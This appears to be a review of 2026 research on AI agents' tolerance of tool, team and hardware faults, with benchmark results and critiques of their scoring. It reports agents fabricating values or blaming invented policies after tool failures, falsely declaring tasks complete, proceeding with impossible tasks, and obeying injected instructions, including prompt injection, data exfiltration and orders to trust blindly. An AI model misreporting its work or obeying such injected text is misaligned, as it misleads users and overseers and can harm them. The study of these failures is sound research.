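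The instructions told each of nine models to judge whether a task was feasible before starting. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with the fewest impossible tasks (23.5%) and Qwen3.5-9B with the most (73.9%). Going ahead used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model at solving ordinary tasks, still went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible ones. Larger models did not consistently do better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did much better than the smallest, but Llama 3.1 405B did worse than Llama 3.1 70B.

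Cheng and colleagues also report that models correctly completed hundreds of the impossible tasks, and suggest that the models had memorised the answers. If so, a model could score higher than it would by completing only the solvable tasks. But the published counts exactly match the number of tasks that each model wrongly went ahead with. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on τ-bench, the count is 106 of 107 tasks, although it solved only 17.0% of the original τ-bench tasks with all its tools. The table therefore probably counts attempts, not correct answers. The models may still have memorised some answers, but these counts don't show how many.

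An agent that can't complete a task must tell the user the truth about why. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company records, such as an account balance. Each time the model retried the tool, it got the same unusable result. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without warning that it was unreliable, or if it blamed a made-up policy or limitation for the missing value. When the tool returned a server error or a timeout, the model gave no dishonest answers in 172 cases under a typical deployment prompt. The rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3% for one kind of fault in which the tool reported success but withheld the value.

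This definition separates two answers that both scored 0 in the MCP-Injector experiment. One was the honest report, mentioned earlier, that a map search was unavailable. In the other, an agent apologised for not having "the ability to run" its fortune-telling tools. By Sethi and colleagues' standard, the apology is probably an unfaithful refusal, because the agent had the tools and they had failed.

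Some models keep answering even when a tool clearly signals that it can't help. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that they couldn't answer from the available documents, and compared a search tool that returned irrelevant passages with one that refused and explained why. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the refusal raised the average share of questions that agents declined to answer from 24.4% to 83.7%, and lowered wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share declined rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The kind of question may matter, since a model may be able to answer a search question from memory, which it can't do for a fictional account balance.

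## What happens when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks right?

In a silent fault, the tool returns a wrong value but the call succeeds, so the harness has nothing to retry and the model reads the value as it would any other result. A retired search tool, by contrast, returns an error on every call, which tells the agent that it needs another way to finish.

Suppose an agent that pays a small company's bills is told to pay a supplier's €700 invoice today if that leaves at least €500 in the account, and otherwise to wait until Friday. The tool it uses to check the balance reads from a copy of the bank's records that stopped updating on Monday.

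| Step | According to the agent's information | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance | €2,400 | €800, because the €1,600 rent went out on Tuesday |
| Apply the rule | €2,400 − €700 = €1,700, so pay | €800 − €700 = €100, so wait |
| Pay the invoice | Payment accepted | Payment accepted |
| Report back | Invoice paid, €1,700 left | €100 left, too little for Thursday's €300 insurance bill |

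After the first step, the agent subtracts correctly and follows the rule, and the payment tool works. Calling the balance tool again would return the same €2,400. A timeout would have done less harm, because the agent would have had no number to subtract from. A program that checks only whether the invoice was paid would mark this task as solved.

Nobody knows how often tools return wrong answers that look right. Wrong outputs made up about 14% of the mix of faults that MCP-Injector took from bug reports, but users can't report wrong values they don't notice.

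### Altering one answer in a recorded run

*AgentCheck* measures the effect of a single wrong answer. It runs the agent once with normal tools and stores every response under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. It then repeats the task, replaying the stored responses except at one chosen call, where an injector alters the response. If the altered response leads the agent to make a call with no stored response, that call goes to the live tool. *AgentCheck* marks the first step where the two runs differ.

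The team wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and ran them on five agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 in each of two harnesses, GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 and Llama 3.3 70B passed 77. Adding up the five agents' results gives 50 runs for each fault type:

| Fault type | What happens | Passed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The answer comes too late | 43 |
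| Server error | The tool returns an error | 47 |
| Permission denied | The tool refuses access | 44 |
| Schema drift | A field has a new name or is missing | 50 |
| Stale data | The value is out of date | 25 |
| Contradiction | Two tools return conflicting values | 26 |
| Wrong answer | The tool answers a different question | 23 |
| Silent empty result | The tool returns nothing, without an error | 21 |
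| Prompt injection | The response contains hidden instructions | 50 |
| Poisoned description | The tool's description contains hidden instructions | 46 |
| False claim | The response contains an invented fact | 49 |
| Data exfiltration | The response tells the agent to send user data away | 39 |

The agents failed 137 of the 600 runs, and 105 of those failures came from stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty tool results. Every agent did worst on these four types. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 29 of 40 such scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 13. The agents usually failed by answering confidently from the bad output rather than by crashing.

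In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The injector replaces the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. The only clue is the year in the tool's response. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini agents presented the census count as current. DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out that it was old and added a 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the 2024 figure.

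An agent can pass without completing the task, so these counts are not stressed success rates. It passes if it reports the problem after a timeout, or warns that the value may be out of date when the data is stale. An agent that attached a warning to every answer would do well, since the score includes no fault-free runs where a needless warning would count against it.

The pass rules may also explain why agents handled false claims much better than wrong answers. An agent passes a false-claim scenario if it doesn't repeat the invented fact, even if it didn't notice the fact was false, but to pass a wrong-answer scenario it has to detect that the answer doesn't match the question.

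The automatic checks also give different results from the study's second measurement, a model judge. The judge labelled 55% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs as treating faulty data as correct, while the checks failed only 12.5%. Since the judge's figure is an upper bound, the true rate probably lies between the two. Small differences between agents also mean little with ten scenarios per type. Llama 3.3 70B passed one wrong-answer scenario in the main comparison and three when the team ran it again as a baseline for testing fixes.

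In that second experiment, retries helped little against silent faults. When the harness repeated failed calls, Llama's passes on timeouts rose from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3. Combining all the fixes raised its passes on empty results from 1 to 7, while its passes on stale, contradictory and off-topic answers each changed by one. The fixes react to errors or malformed responses, and those last three kinds of answer contain neither.

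### Corrupting answers across a benchmark

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, measured how much task success agents lose when their information is poor. From logs of conversations between users and agents, they derived five kinds of tool noise:

- failed calls
- incomplete responses
- factually wrong outputs
- misleading content
- large amounts of irrelevant material

Only failed calls are clearly signalled. The study also covers five kinds of user noise: ambiguous, contradictory or padded instructions, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge.

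A language model produces the noise by rewriting a tool's response or a user's message. The team repeatedly revised this model's instructions so that its rewrites hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. It then used the same instructions for every agent it tested. Keeping tasks solvable avoids permanent faults that no agent could overcome. But because the instructions were tuned to do the most harm, the noise is closer to a worst case than to the errors that occur in ordinary use.

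The study tested 24 models, some both with and without extended reasoning before each step, and ran each task four times. Two of the benchmarks involve conversation with a user. They are τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench, which includes delivery and in-store services. The third set consists of search questions that require several facts. Averaging the published scores over all 25 model settings gives:

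| | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| Search questions | 36% | 29% | not tested |

Tool noise therefore lowered scores by about 22 points on τ²-bench, 10 on VitaBench and 7 on search questions. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 20.8%, which must be relative, since the average drop across all noisy conditions is about 11 points.

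Tool noise also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-Max with reasoning had the best clean score on τ²-bench, 87%, but lost 31 points to noise. GPT-5.2 started at 81% and lost 20 points, so it scored higher than Qwen3-Max under noise. OpenAI's o3 lost the least, 13 points.

The team concludes that reasoning doesn't protect an agent from noise, and that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios. In the transcripts, these models often mistook the noise for a meaningful signal and built an argument around it. The published scores under tool noise only partly support the team's conclusions. Reasoning models lost a smaller share of their clean score than other models on τ²-bench (31% against 38%) and VitaBench (20% against 26%), and a larger share only on search questions (22% against 18%).

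Failed calls did the most damage of the five kinds of tool noise, which seems to contradict *AgentCheck*. Different scoring rules probably explain much of this. An agent that honestly reports an outage passes in *AgentCheck*, but Wang and colleagues require it to complete the task.

The detailed scores for each kind of noise need checking before anyone relies on them. For 15 of 16 models, the airline score under misleading tool content matches the score under ambiguous user instructions to a tenth of a point. This can hardly be chance, and a copying mistake seems likely. The overall averages come from a different table and may be unaffected.

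### Search agents that read false documents

Search agents answer a question by searching repeatedly and reading what they find. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one new document for each query. It controlled three properties of the documents separately: whether the source looks credible, whether the text is relevant to the query, and whether its claims are true. In each test, one property held for all, half or none of the documents, while the other two held for all.

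Twelve systems each answered 200 questions from each of two datasets under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgements of whether the claims were true matched the intended label 85.5% of the time. Most of the mismatches were documents labelled true that the checkers judged false, so even the clean condition contained some errors.

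Agents were less likely to reject false documents than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small model trained for scientific search, declined to answer 38.0% of questions when every document was irrelevant, but only 15.2% when every document was relevant but false. DR-Tulu, a model trained to write long reports with citations, gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones. Some agents also ignored obvious signs that a source was unreliable. Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly whether its documents appeared to come from reputable sites or from known fake-news sites. The claims were true in both cases, so this did no harm in the test, but it suggests that the model made little use of information about the source.

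When every document is false, the best response is to decline. Rousseau and colleagues therefore proposed a score that gives a run:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − ρ for declining to answer or running out of searches
- 0 for a wrong or badly formatted answer

Here ρ is the share of credible-looking documents, times the share of relevant ones, times the share of true ones. If every document is false, ρ is 0 and declining earns full marks. If all the documents are good, declining earns nothing. The results below average the three ways of degrading the documents:

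| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, fully degraded documents | Reliability-aware score, fully degraded documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 83% | 41% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63% | 27% | 0.96 |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 35% | 0.37 |
| AutoRefine | 67% | 28% | 0.28 |

Search-R1 is more accurate than GPT-5 mini on degraded documents, but GPT-5 mini does better on the other score, because Search-R1 mostly gives wrong answers where GPT-5 mini gives no answer. However, GPT-5 mini at high effort often reached its limit of 100 searches without answering. This counts as much toward the score as telling the user that the evidence is poor, which a user would find far more helpful.

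What a model has memorised can hide the effect of a silent fault. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 60% correctly even though every document was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose material is too recent for the models to have memorised, accuracy fell almost to zero. Consistent with this, the systems answered many HotpotQA questions correctly without any search tool, but almost no BrowseComp-Plus questions. BrowseComp-Plus is the better guide for an agent that reads account balances, because a model can't have memorised those either.

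### Pages that confirm something that didn't happen

A false confirmation is a silent fault in which a tool reports success without making the intended change. A website can display "Saved" when the server stored nothing, or a robot's controller can report that an unfinished movement succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes false confirmations in its benchmark, BreakingWeb. BreakingWeb appears to be the published form of a project with software named WebStress and documentation titled *PrimBench*.

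BreakingWeb has 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including an email service, a shop and a patient portal. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once on an altered one. Some alterations are silent, such as false confirmations and outdated pages. Others are visible errors, delays or near-identical products. A program compares the server's records before and after the run, so a false message on the page doesn't affect its result.

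For six agents that read the page as text, average success fell 22.9 points, from 56% on the normal sites to 33% on the altered ones. In a false confirmation, the server ignores a request but returns the code for success, sometimes with a "Saved" message. False confirmations caused more failures than any other alteration that was about as common, and agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that contained one. In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to request a return for a shop order, a task it had completed on the normal site. It sent the request, received the false confirmation and declared the task finished at step five without checking the order's status.

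Some of these runs would have failed anyway, so the 70% does not measure the reliability gap. A separate comparison gives a better idea of the loss. Success fell by 51.5 points on tasks where silent failures were the only change, compared with 4.8 points on tasks where the only change was added near-identical items. Yin and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal evidence, because the groups contain different tasks.

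An agent's own report of success becomes less useful under these conditions. Of the altered runs that the six agents declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. The alterations explain only part of this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 28% of tasks on the normal sites. *StressWeb* (2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, also found that disturbances on web pages made agents worse at judging whether they had succeeded.

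People coped better than the agents with BreakingWeb. On a subset of 140 tasks, their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on a first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task straight away. On tasks where the main difficulty was checking that an action had worked, people lost 10 points, while the six agents lost 25 to 39 points on the full set of such tasks. The information needed to notice the problem was therefore available, but agents often didn't look for it.

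### What an agent could reasonably detect

The company's bill-paying agent could have used several checks, each of which catches a different kind of error.

An agent can catch some wrong answers by checking the value itself, such as a balance of minus €40 million or a date in the future. An old date is also a clue, as in the question about India's population. But €2,400 is an ordinary balance for a small company, so a range check would accept it. If the response had included "as of Monday", the agent could have noticed the problem.

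An agent can catch a stale bank balance by checking a second source. The bank's list of transactions, for example, would have shown Tuesday's rent, which the balance left out. Suppose each source is stale 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both will be stale in only one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Exactly one will be stale in about 2% of cases, and the agent can ask a person if the two disagree. If both sources read from the same outdated copy, they will agree, and the agent will still be wrong 1% of the time.

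Search agents can compare sources in the same way. When half of the documents in *DeepStress* were false, the true ones all drew on the same evidence, while the false ones did not agree with one another. An agent that searched several times could therefore look for the claim that kept recurring. This strategy would fail if the false documents all contained the same mistake.

**Reading back the result.** After saving a record, an agent can open it again to check that the change is there. This would catch many of BreakingWeb's false confirmations, and because some of those forms work properly after the first few attempts, the agent could then save again. With a payment, the bank's new balance of €100 would reveal the mistake only after the money had gone.

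The page an agent reads to check a change can itself be out of date. *PrimBench* describes an alteration in which the first few reads return old data even though the change has gone through. If the agent concludes that its save failed and repeats it, it may create a duplicate, much as a lost reply can lead an agent to hold a second seat.

Some alterations are impossible for an agent to detect, however capable it is. Suppose the balance tool returns only the number 2,400, and the agent has no other access to the account. The tool's output is the same whether the balance is current or stale, so the agent cannot act differently in the two cases. If it always pays, it will rely on a stale balance in 1% of cases. If it always asks a person first, it will avoid those mistakes but ask needlessly in the other 99%. The better policy depends on how much harm a wrong payment does compared with an interruption.

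Testers should therefore separate such cases from faults that an agent could have noticed, and from tasks that a permanent fault has made unsolvable. Yin and colleagues exclude faults that an agent could not notice. They require every alteration in BreakingWeb to be visible in the page's structure, in the server's status code or when the agent reads a form back, because otherwise it "would test luck rather than capability".

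## Do multi-agent systems and robots show the same losses?

Multi-agent systems and robots show broadly the same losses as single agents. They recover from many faults that produce a clear error, and lose more when false information looks normal or there is no other way to do the task. But in a team, one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, so the mistake can spread, or another agent can catch it. A robot can also fail to move or see properly while all its software works, and it may have to stop before its language model has time to respond.

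### How a fault spreads through a team

A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents that exchange messages, usually in ordinary language. Suppose the small company from the previous section splits its bill-paying among three agents. The first reads the bank balance, the second decides whether to pay, and the third makes the payment. If the first agent reads the outdated balance of €2,400, it passes that number to the second, perhaps without the date that came with it.

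Faults can also start inside the team. A message may get lost or arrive incomplete, the shared memory may drop the rule about keeping €500 in the account, or the first agent may misread a correct balance. Tool-fault tests of a single agent don't cover such misreadings, but in a team they count as faults because the second agent depends on what the first one reports.

A checking agent can stop the error only if it has different information, such as the bank's list of transactions. The same is true when a single agent consults a second source.

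### MAS-FIRE: 15 faults in three systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault in three ways:

| Group | Types of fault | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan that can't be carried out; missing key information | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Memory | Deleted history; over-compressed context | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Reasoning | Made-up facts | Rewrite an agent's output |
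| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter value; wrong parameter format | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Configuration | Conflicting roles; order to trust another agent blindly | Change a prompt |
| Instruction | Contradictory request; vague request | Change a prompt |
| Communication | Message returned to its sender; message repeated many times; message sent to the wrong agents | Reroute messages |

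The three systems tested each did a different kind of task. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles, with a message pool that all its agents can read. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and has a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that follows them, and its task was to shop on a simulated website. Without faults, MetaGPT solved 99.0% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 89.0% with DeepSeek-V3, Table-Critic solved 87.0% and 78.3%, and Camel solved 37.8% and 33.0%.

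The team's robustness score is the share of tasks solved without faults that the system still solves with them. Where the two models differed, the table gives the range:

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Order to trust blindly | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | 17–41% |

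Faults that ordinary software can detect did far less damage. MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes under communication faults, because its code filters out repeated and misdirected messages before a model reads them. Errors in a tool call's values or format also did little damage in most cases, because the failed call returned an error and the system tried again. But when the injector put made-up facts into an agent's output, MetaGPT kept only 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Single agents also handle faults that produce an error signal better than faults that don't.

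Some of these losses are very large in percentage points. With GPT-5, the unworkable plans would lower MetaGPT's success rate from 99% to about 55%, assuming it completed no tasks under faults that it had failed without them. But every run was meant to contain a fault, so this drop is closer to the loss in runs with faults than to the loss at a realistic fault rate.

Some of the low scores also reflect tasks that had become impossible. In one example of a vague request, the injector replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". No agent can reliably work out the original request from that, and Jia and colleagues don't report a best attainable score. They also ran each task only once per condition, so some of the successes without faults that they compared against were probably luck. This matters most for Camel, which solved only about a third of its tasks without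 faults.

The order to trust blindly did far more damage with the stronger model than with the weaker one. The injector told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's answers without checking them, then put errors into those answers. With GPT-5, the system kept 6.32% of its successes (22 of 348 tasks). With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it kept 70.61% (221 of 313). Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 obeyed the faulty instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. This is plausible, but one figure they give in support may simply be the failure rate. They report that the judge accepted the bad reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failed cases, which is exactly 100 minus 6.32.

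### The arrangement of agents

Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops, in which one agent checks another's work and returns it, tolerate faults better than linear sequences. Their figures fit this conclusion. When plans were unworkable, the share of its successes that Table-Critic kept was about 45 percentage points higher than MetaGPT's. MetaGPT's shared message pool also seems to have helped it recover missing information, since it kept over 90% of its successes when information was missing, compared with about 67% for Camel. But MetaGPT wrote code, Table-Critic read tables and Camel shopped, so the tasks may explain part of these differences.

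Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, gave the same 100 tasks to three arrangements of agents and disturbed the messages between them. In the sequential arrangement, a worker's evidence passes through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. The flat arrangement also sends the evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates the work and receives the evidence. Under faults, the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

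The second path explains most of this difference. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the next agent, the flat arrangement succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either of the other arrangements. When the fault occurred earlier, before the paths divided, the advantage was less than one point. In five of the six fault conditions behind the 53.0% figure, the fault occurred after the worker had produced its evidence, when the second path could help. The injector did not disrupt that path. In a smaller follow-up test with faults on every path, the flat arrangement failed in all 18 runs.

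The scoring also produces low figures that make performance look worse than it would to a user. A run could fail because the required evidence hadn't arrived, even if the final answer was right. This happened in one task on a discussion forum.

Being able to gather information again worked as well as having a second path. In website-administration tasks, the agents sometimes lost a tool result but could look at the site again. In 82 of 110 such runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. Single agents faced a similar problem in PlanBench-XL, where tools were blocked and they had to find the missing information elsewhere.

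Extra paths helped little with silent faults. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. None were silent when the worker's evidence failed to arrive at all. The flat arrangement had far fewer failures overall than the other two, but 51.6% of its failures were silent, compared with about 18% in the others. An operator who adds a path may therefore see fewer failures but find the remaining ones harder to notice.

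The loss also depends on how many agents receive the same false information. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, changed facts such as names, dates and quantities in the material for questions that require several documents. They tested six arrangements of agents with three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared material received the altered version, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. In that case the other agents still had correct material, much like the checking agent that reads the bank's transactions.

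More connections between agents don't necessarily help when all the agents have the same wrong facts. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents when all of them received the altered material, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with a feedback loop. As with single agents, a higher clean score did not guarantee a smaller loss. The largest model had the best clean accuracy in every arrangement, yet it still lost 21 to 33 points in the six multi-agent systems.

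Multi-agent systems that are all called hierarchical can differ in how well they tolerate faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that hierarchical systems lost the least, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In these systems, one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical arrangement had a single worker and one path for its evidence, and it did as badly as their sequential one. Fault tolerance seems to depend more on whether another agent can check or replace the missing information than on whether one agent is in charge.

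### BT-Agent: faults in a robot's actions

A robot's tools are physical actions, which can fail in ways that a database query can't. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose language model chooses skills such as going to a place, photographing an object or pressing a button. A behaviour tree, a fixed program that developers write in advance, carries out each skill and keeps checking whether it is safe to continue.

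The fault tests used 161 tasks in a text simulation, which keeps track of where the robot is and what it can see but does not simulate its physical movement. The team ran each task three times per configuration, with these faults switched on or off:

| Group | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Localisation | The robot's position is outdated or missing, or jumps without a report |
| Navigation | The robot doesn't move, runs out of time or stops short |
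| Route | Something blocks the way, or the route is unavailable |
| Viewpoint | The robot reports arrival but is at the wrong viewpoint |
| Interaction | A press stops short and doesn't activate its target |
| Perception | The analysis of a photograph produces no evidence |

Hübel and colleagues compared BT-Agent with three other designs that used the same skills and checks. Act chooses each command directly, ReAct reasons first, and an adapted version of CaP-X writes programs. The table gives success without faults, then with them, for three sizes of Qwen3.5 model:

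| Model size (parameters) | Act | ReAct | CaP-X | BT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 35.6% → 28.6% | 41.4% → 34.8% | 1.7% → 0.6% | 51.6% → 42.2% |
| 9 billion | 42.7% → 33.7% | 49.7% → 45.8% | 17.8% → 9.9% | 54.7% → 52.4% |
| 27 billion | 62.5% → 54.2% | 62.9% → 54.9% | 36.2% → 21.9% | 62.9% → 56.7% |

BT-Agent had the highest success rate under faults at every model size, but its success rate didn't always drop the least. With the smallest model, BT-Agent's fell 9.4 points and ReAct's fell 6.6. BT-Agent still led under faults at that size because it started from a higher success rate without faults.

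BT-Agent's measured loss rose with model size, from 2.3 points at 9 billion parameters to 6.2 at 27 billion and 8.5 at 122 billion, where success fell from 67.7% to 59.2%. The 2.3-point figure is especially uncertain because the same 9-billion-parameter configuration scored 54.7% in one set of fault-free runs and 58.0% in another. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the apparent effect of the faults.

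BT-Agent and ReAct, both using the smallest model, completed a breakfast task when no faults were injected. In the run with faults, they received identical observations until the injector blocked the route. BT-Agent then moved to a different viewpoint and finished. ReAct kept trying the blocked approach, later took a series of unsuccessful photographs, and ran out of steps. Agents with a retired tool made the same mistake by repeating the failed call.

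In some faults, the robot received a false report that an unfinished action had succeeded. In the viewpoint fault, the navigation skill reports that the robot has arrived, but the object it needs to photograph may not be visible from there. To recover, the agent must compare the report with what the cameras show, much as a web agent must reopen a form to check that it saved. Hübel and colleagues give only a total for all the faults, so their results don't show whether these false reports did more harm than a visible blockage.

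Physical simulation reduced success more than the injected faults did. The team ran 39 of the tasks both as text and in Habitat, a simulator with camera images and movement, using a 9-billion-parameter model and no injected faults. Across the four designs, 293 of 468 text runs succeeded (63%), compared with 188 of the Habitat runs (40%). In one task, two of the robot's vision skills gave conflicting results on whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the robot repeatedly failed to photograph it. A text test includes such vision and movement problems only if its designers think to inject them.

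Robots also have less time to respond than text agents, which can usually wait a few seconds for the model's next action. A moving robot may hit something in that time. On a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot that ran the whole system on board, the team interrupted navigation nine times with operator commands, timeouts and simulated low-battery warnings. The behaviour tree cut the commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds. The model's next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds after the operator commands and timeouts.

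### Faults in the computing hardware

Faults can also occur in the chips that run an agent's model. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped a single bit in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. They tested three open models, without tools, on 13 benchmarks of reasoning, languages, mathematics and code. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers.

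The accuracy loss depended heavily on which bit flipped. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format, and flipping the bit that most affects a number's size lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 62.79%. Every faulty run contained a flip, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy a model loses at normal hardware error rates. Error-correcting memory also repairs many single flips, but not every part of a chip has this protection.

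Hardware faults can be silent too. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in model weights at increasing rates. At low rates, the corrupted answers were mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning. They turned into strings of nonsense only at high rates. An agent has an obvious reason to reject nonsense from another agent, but a fluent wrong answer looks like any other message.

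## What makes an agent more tolerant of faults?

An agent's tolerance of faults could come from the general ability of its model, from training the model on failures, or from the harness. Commercial agents usually differ in all three, so comparing two products doesn't show which factor made the difference. To find out, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others constant.

### Better models

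Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A quarter have a single route, a quarter offer substitutes for one step, a quarter let the agent replace one chain of tools with another, and the rest combine several such choices. Nine models attempted the tasks without faults and with four kinds of fault, each either signalled or silent and either transient or permanent.

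Each model ran with two prompts. The standard prompt orders the agent to complete every part of the request and doesn't mention faults. The other warns that tools may fail or return odd data, asks the agent to check whether values make sense, and tells it to stop and report the problem if no tool can do a required step. Three of the models had these success rates:

| Model and prompt | No faults | Signalled, transient | Signalled, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
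|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, standard | 69.75% | 68.00% | 34.75% | 12.00% | 9.75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, warned | 68.00% | 71.25% | 46.75% | 25.50% | 19.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

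Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without faults, but brief error messages lowered its score by 28 points with the standard prompt and by less than one point when the prompt warned that tools can fail. The model could retry a call, but often didn't without the warning.

The prompt also matters when a permanent fault blocks the only way to complete a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly stopped and said so in 9% of these tasks with the standard prompt and 60% with the warning. The standard prompt instructs the agent to complete everything, so the low figure may partly reflect obedience to a bad instruction.

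Agents still struggled with silent faults when given the warning, even though Zhu and colleagues used obviously wrong values, such as a price of −$50. Their description suggests that the fault-free runs always used the standard prompt, without the warning. If so, the results don't show whether the warning makes agents reject good data.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task success. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88:

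17.85 / 4.88 = 3.66

The arithmetic is right, but six models from four developers can't isolate the effect of size, and the paper gives no margin of error. Two of the six are from the Qwen3.5 series and have 35 and 397 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, the smaller solved 41.5% of tasks when no faults were injected, and the larger solved 42.0%. Their recovery rates, averaged over the four kinds of fault, were 29.5% and 29.6%. An elevenfold increase in size made almost no difference to either measure, so the slopes must come largely from differences between developers' models, which vary in much more than size. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b was also inconclusive.

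Newer models have improved at one kind of recovery, finding out what happened before acting again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases. In some runs, a service carried out all or part of a request, but the agent received a timeout or a server error. In 83% of these runs, GPT-4.1 repeated an action that had already taken effect. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 21%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

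### Training on failed calls

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained four open models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use. About 80% of the examples contained a failure followed by a recovery that GPT-5 had written, and the rest were ordinary successful runs, included to preserve the models' existing skills. When the finished agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the remedy listed there. The recovery rates show how much each part contributed:

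| Model | Untrained | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

For Llama, the lookup added more than the training did. The lookup is part of the harness, since it gives the model a remedy when a failure occurs.

These rates probably overstate what the agents would achieve elsewhere. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools, and graded the runs against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. An agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries therefore has an advantage in this test.

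Vuddanti and colleagues also tested errors that were missing from the stored list, and report that the agents recovered from at least 79% of them. But for all four models, the recovery rates in this test match their main results after rounding. The same figures seem to appear twice, so they provide no separate evidence about unfamiliar faults.

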